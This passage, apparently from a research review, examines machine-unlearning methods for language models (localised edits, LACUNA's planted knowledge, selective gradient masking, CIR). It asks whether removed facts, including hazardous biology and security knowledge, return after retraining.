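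The relearning result comes from this one task. When the researchers changed the sport of every basketball player, retraining on half of the players unsurprisingly taught the model about the rest. On a broader set of facts, retraining recovered nothing, no matter where the edit had been made. Guo and colleagues also found that probes could still identify the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after edits guided by causal tracing, but much less accurately after lookup edits. This difference is less impressive than it sounds, because they had used similar probes to choose the lookup layers.

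By contrast, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* that unlearning in a random 10% of value vectors balanced forgetting and retention better than unlearning in the 10% picked out by any of three localisation methods. Value vectors are the sets of weights that determine what each MLP unit adds to the residual stream. The experiments used questions about invented authors and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

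Perhaps the localisation methods had simply picked the wrong vectors. To rule this out, Lee and colleagues made sure they knew the right ones:

1. They trained a model on the retain set only.
2. They chose 10% of the value vectors at random and trained only those on the forget set.
3. They carried out the unlearning in those same vectors, and separately in a different random 10%.

Lee and colleagues compared the two locations with four unlearning methods, two models and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention, using five random seeds. The right location did better in 9 of the 16 comparisons and the wrong one in 7, and no difference was close to statistically significant. With NPO on the 7-billion-parameter model, for example, one measure was 0.639 for the right location and 0.638 for the wrong one. They then trained the MLPs directly to reproduce the outputs of the model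 from step 1, which had not been trained on the forget set. Changing the wrong vectors worked about as well as changing the right ones.

Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning test in these comparisons, and this probably explains much of the conflict. When they unlearned in the wrong vectors, the vectors that had learned the facts didn't change at all. By Deeb and Roger's definition, the information must still have been in the weights, however well the model had stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger's test of their own method used much the same arrangement, with the knowledge in one half of the layers and the unlearning in the other, and retraining brought most of it back. So the location may make little difference to efficacy and specificity but a lot to persistence. (Unlearning in the right vectors doesn't guarantee removal either, since those vectors can also learn to suppress an answer.)

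### Knowledge planted in known weights

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, combined planted knowledge with a relearning test. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the eligible weights; with 1% or 2%, the models didn't memorise enough. Text about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all of them. The forget set came from three groups and the retain set from the other three, so the researchers knew which 15% of the eligible weights had learned what the model should forget.

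Boglioni and colleagues then measured how precisely each unlearning method targeted those weights. Every weight gets a score for how much, or in what direction, unlearning changed it. Precision is the chance that a randomly chosen weight from the right 15% has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside it. Suppose unlearning changes two weights from the right 15% by 0.3 and 0.1, and two weights from outside it by 0.2 and 0.05. The right weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so precision is 0.75. A method that ignored the location would get 0.5. They tried several kinds of score and used the best result for each method.

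They tested AlphaEdit and two other standard methods, MemFlex and SimNPO. MemFlex uses gradients to choose which modules to change, and SimNPO lowers the probability of the forget-set answers without choosing a location. They compared these with OracleGrad, which is ordinary gradient difference with the correct weights supplied in advance. The table gives the results for email addresses.

| Method | Precision, 1B model | Precision, 7B model | Forget-set tokens still right, 1B model | Change in MMLU score, 7B model |
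|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 63.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 0.500 | 36.8% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 0.512 | 17.7% | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 0.911 | 1.6% | −1.5 |

OracleGrad has high precision because it could change only the right weights. SimNPO suppressed most of the addresses even though its precision was barely above chance. In the larger model, it also severely damaged general knowledge.

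For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model on personal details of other invented people. They then asked about each of the 100 people in the forget set 200 times and counted the people whose details the model revealed at least once. OracleGrad leaked email addresses for the fewest people, SimNPO for more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex for large parts of the forget set. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust.

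The comparison with AlphaEdit is weak evidence for this. After AlphaEdit, the smaller model still got 63% of the tokens right before any retraining, so many of the addresses it leaked had probably never been removed. The comparison with SimNPO is better evidence, but the two methods differ in both their training objective and where they make changes. A cleaner experiment would run gradient difference on the right weights and on an equally large random set of weights, as Lee and colleagues did, and then apply the relearning test to both.

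Precision also made no visible difference for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers. SimNPO resisted the relearning test as well as OracleGrad did, although its precision in the smaller model was about 0.515, against 0.914 for OracleGrad. In one comparison, the two methods leaked the same people's licence numbers, which suggests that some details are hard to unlearn with any method. In one setting, MemFlex leaked nobody's phone number despite a precision of 0.5.

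Planted knowledge may also be unlike the knowledge that models acquire naturally. The weights that held the planted knowledge were scattered at random across the model, so their position couldn't help a method find them. Natural knowledge could be easier to find if its storage follows the model's structure, as Guo and colleagues' lookup layers do, or it could be so spread out that no small set of weights contains it. Boglioni and colleagues accept that memory may not be very localised in ordinary models. They suggest that developers who train on sensitive data might confine it to chosen weights from the start.

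### Choosing the location before training

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with a method called selective gradient masking (SGTM). They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. In each layer they set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units. Training on articles labelled as biology could change only these parts. For a tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched these parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole model. After training, the researchers set the reserved parts to zero.

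This is a permanent ablation that doesn't require anyone to find where the model stores the knowledge. It also copes fairly well with labelling errors, because even unlabelled text about the topic tends to change the reserved parts. Shilov and colleagues trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. The rest of the model learned only as much Spanish as it would have from ordinary training on 0.5% to 2% of that text.

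Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the Wikipedia model on biology and counted the steps until it predicted biology articles as well as a model trained on everything. This took 50 steps after RMU and 350 after SGTM. Step counts are hard to interpret without a baseline, as Deeb and Roger point out, but this experiment has one. A model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 350 steps, and one trained on everything except the biology articles needed 325. Restoring the knowledge after SGTM therefore took about as many steps as teaching it to a model that had never seen those articles.

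SGTM needs about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance. The researchers tested it on models that were tiny by current standards, and they measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. The biggest practical limit is that a developer has to decide what to isolate before training, so SGTM can't help with a deletion request for a model that is already in use.

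### Doing less damage

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, remove knowledge from models that are already trained, without trying to locate individual facts. They think unlearning fails to last because it mostly damages general concepts that many facts share, so retraining on almost any related text repairs those concepts and brings the removed fact back.

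Suppose the activation is (5, 1, 0) for a prompt about the capital of France and (5, 0, 1) for one about the capital of Spain. The 5 represents what the prompts have in common. An update that makes "Paris" less likely changes a row of weights in proportion to −(5, 1, 0). Its effect on each prompt is proportional to the dot product of that vector and the prompt's activation, which is −26 for France and −25 for Spain, so the model forgets Madrid almost as much as Paris. Removing the shared part first makes the update −(0, 1, 0), which has an effect of −1 for France and 0 for Spain. Sondej and Yang estimated that in a small Llama model, unlearning the French capital without this removal would disrupt the Spanish one 84% as strongly, based on the similarity of the updates for the two facts.

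CIR finds the shared part by computing the directions along which activations vary most across the forget set. It removes those directions and the average activation, and does the same for the gradients, before calculating each update. Removing anywhere from 12 to 48 directions of each kind worked about equally well.

To test the link between damage and reversibility, Sondej and Yang ran unlearning 50 times and retrained the model after each run. Retraining generally did not reverse the unlearning done before the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%, but it usually reversed the unlearning done after that point. They chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold for which this pattern held, so the threshold may well differ for another model or dataset. Letting CIR do up to 1% damage hardly improved its results after retraining, which gives the general link some further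 support.

They compared CIR with two other methods on hazardous biology and computer security questions in Llama-3.1-8B, using a relearning test like Deeb and Roger's. They stopped CIR when it had damaged general performance by 0.1%, and the others at 3%. After retraining, CIR had lowered accuracy 80 times as much as the best alternative in biology and 30 times as much in security. Accuracy on four-option questions can fall by at most 75 points before it reaches chance, so the biology ratio is large because the best alternative must have lowered accuracy by less than a point.

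The choice of layers still mattered somewhat. In a search on the security questions, accuracy after retraining was 37% when CIR targeted layers 6 to 12, and between 41% and 48% when it targeted other ranges. Sondej and Yang found the best range by trying several, which a team can do without deciding between rival explanations of where the facts are.

CIR is designed for facts, whose specific representations are rare. A tendency such as deceptiveness may use representations common in ordinary text, so removing the common directions could remove the target too. Unlearning a fact in one language may also leave it intact in another. By the same measure of similarity between updates, unlearning the capital of France in English transferred 48% as strongly to Spanish, but only 16% to Russian and 4% to Portuguese.

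### Whether persistence demands a better explanation

Unlearning plausibly needs a better explanation of the model than changing an output does. A team can change an answer by intervening at any point the answer depends on, and a model may have many such points. But to remove the knowledge, the team has to change every part of the model from which later training could recover the answer, so it has to know where the knowledge is.

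Two explanations can predict the same output after an intervention but differ on whether removed knowledge can return. Suppose that under one explanation, layer 6 looks up a fact and layer 20 copies it into the answer, while under another, layer 20 stores the fact. Both predict that ablating layer 20 will stop the answer, so a team that only wants to stop the answer doesn't need to choose between them. But if the first is correct, the fact is still in layer 6, and retraining might let the model retrieve it another way. Guo and colleagues' results with athletes fit this description. An unstable localisation is therefore a bigger problem for a team that wants to remove knowledge than for one that wants to change an answer.

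The team may not need to know exactly where the knowledge is. If one analysis points to layers 5 to 8 and another to layers 7 to 10, the team could unlearn in all of layers 5 to 10. This risks more damage to other knowledge, and Sondej and Yang's results suggest that such damage makes unlearning easier to reverse. CIR avoids much of this damage, and it only requires finding the region that contains the common representations, not labeling each direction inside it. SGTM needs no explanation of where a trained model stores biology, because the developer decides that in advance. SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on phone numbers, so precise targeting isn't always necessary for unlearning to persist.

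A team can also test whether an edit survives the later training it expects to do. If the company with the dose edit plans to fine-tune its assistant on new clinic conversations, it can fine-tune a copy first and check whether the old dose returns. This check works regardless of where the model stores the old dose, and the company can repeat it before every update.

Relearning tests aren't enough for a developer who wants to publish a model's weights after unlearning dangerous knowledge, because anyone can then train the model further and the developer can't take the weights back. The tests can show that unlearning has failed, but passing a few of them is only weak evidence that a determined person couldn't recover the knowledge. The developer would need a reason to expect that untried methods will fail too. A reliable account of where the knowledge was and how unlearning removed it could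 provide that reason, but an account that changes with the random seed isn't reliable enough. If that is all the developer has, it would be safer to keep the knowledge out of the model during training or not publish the weights.
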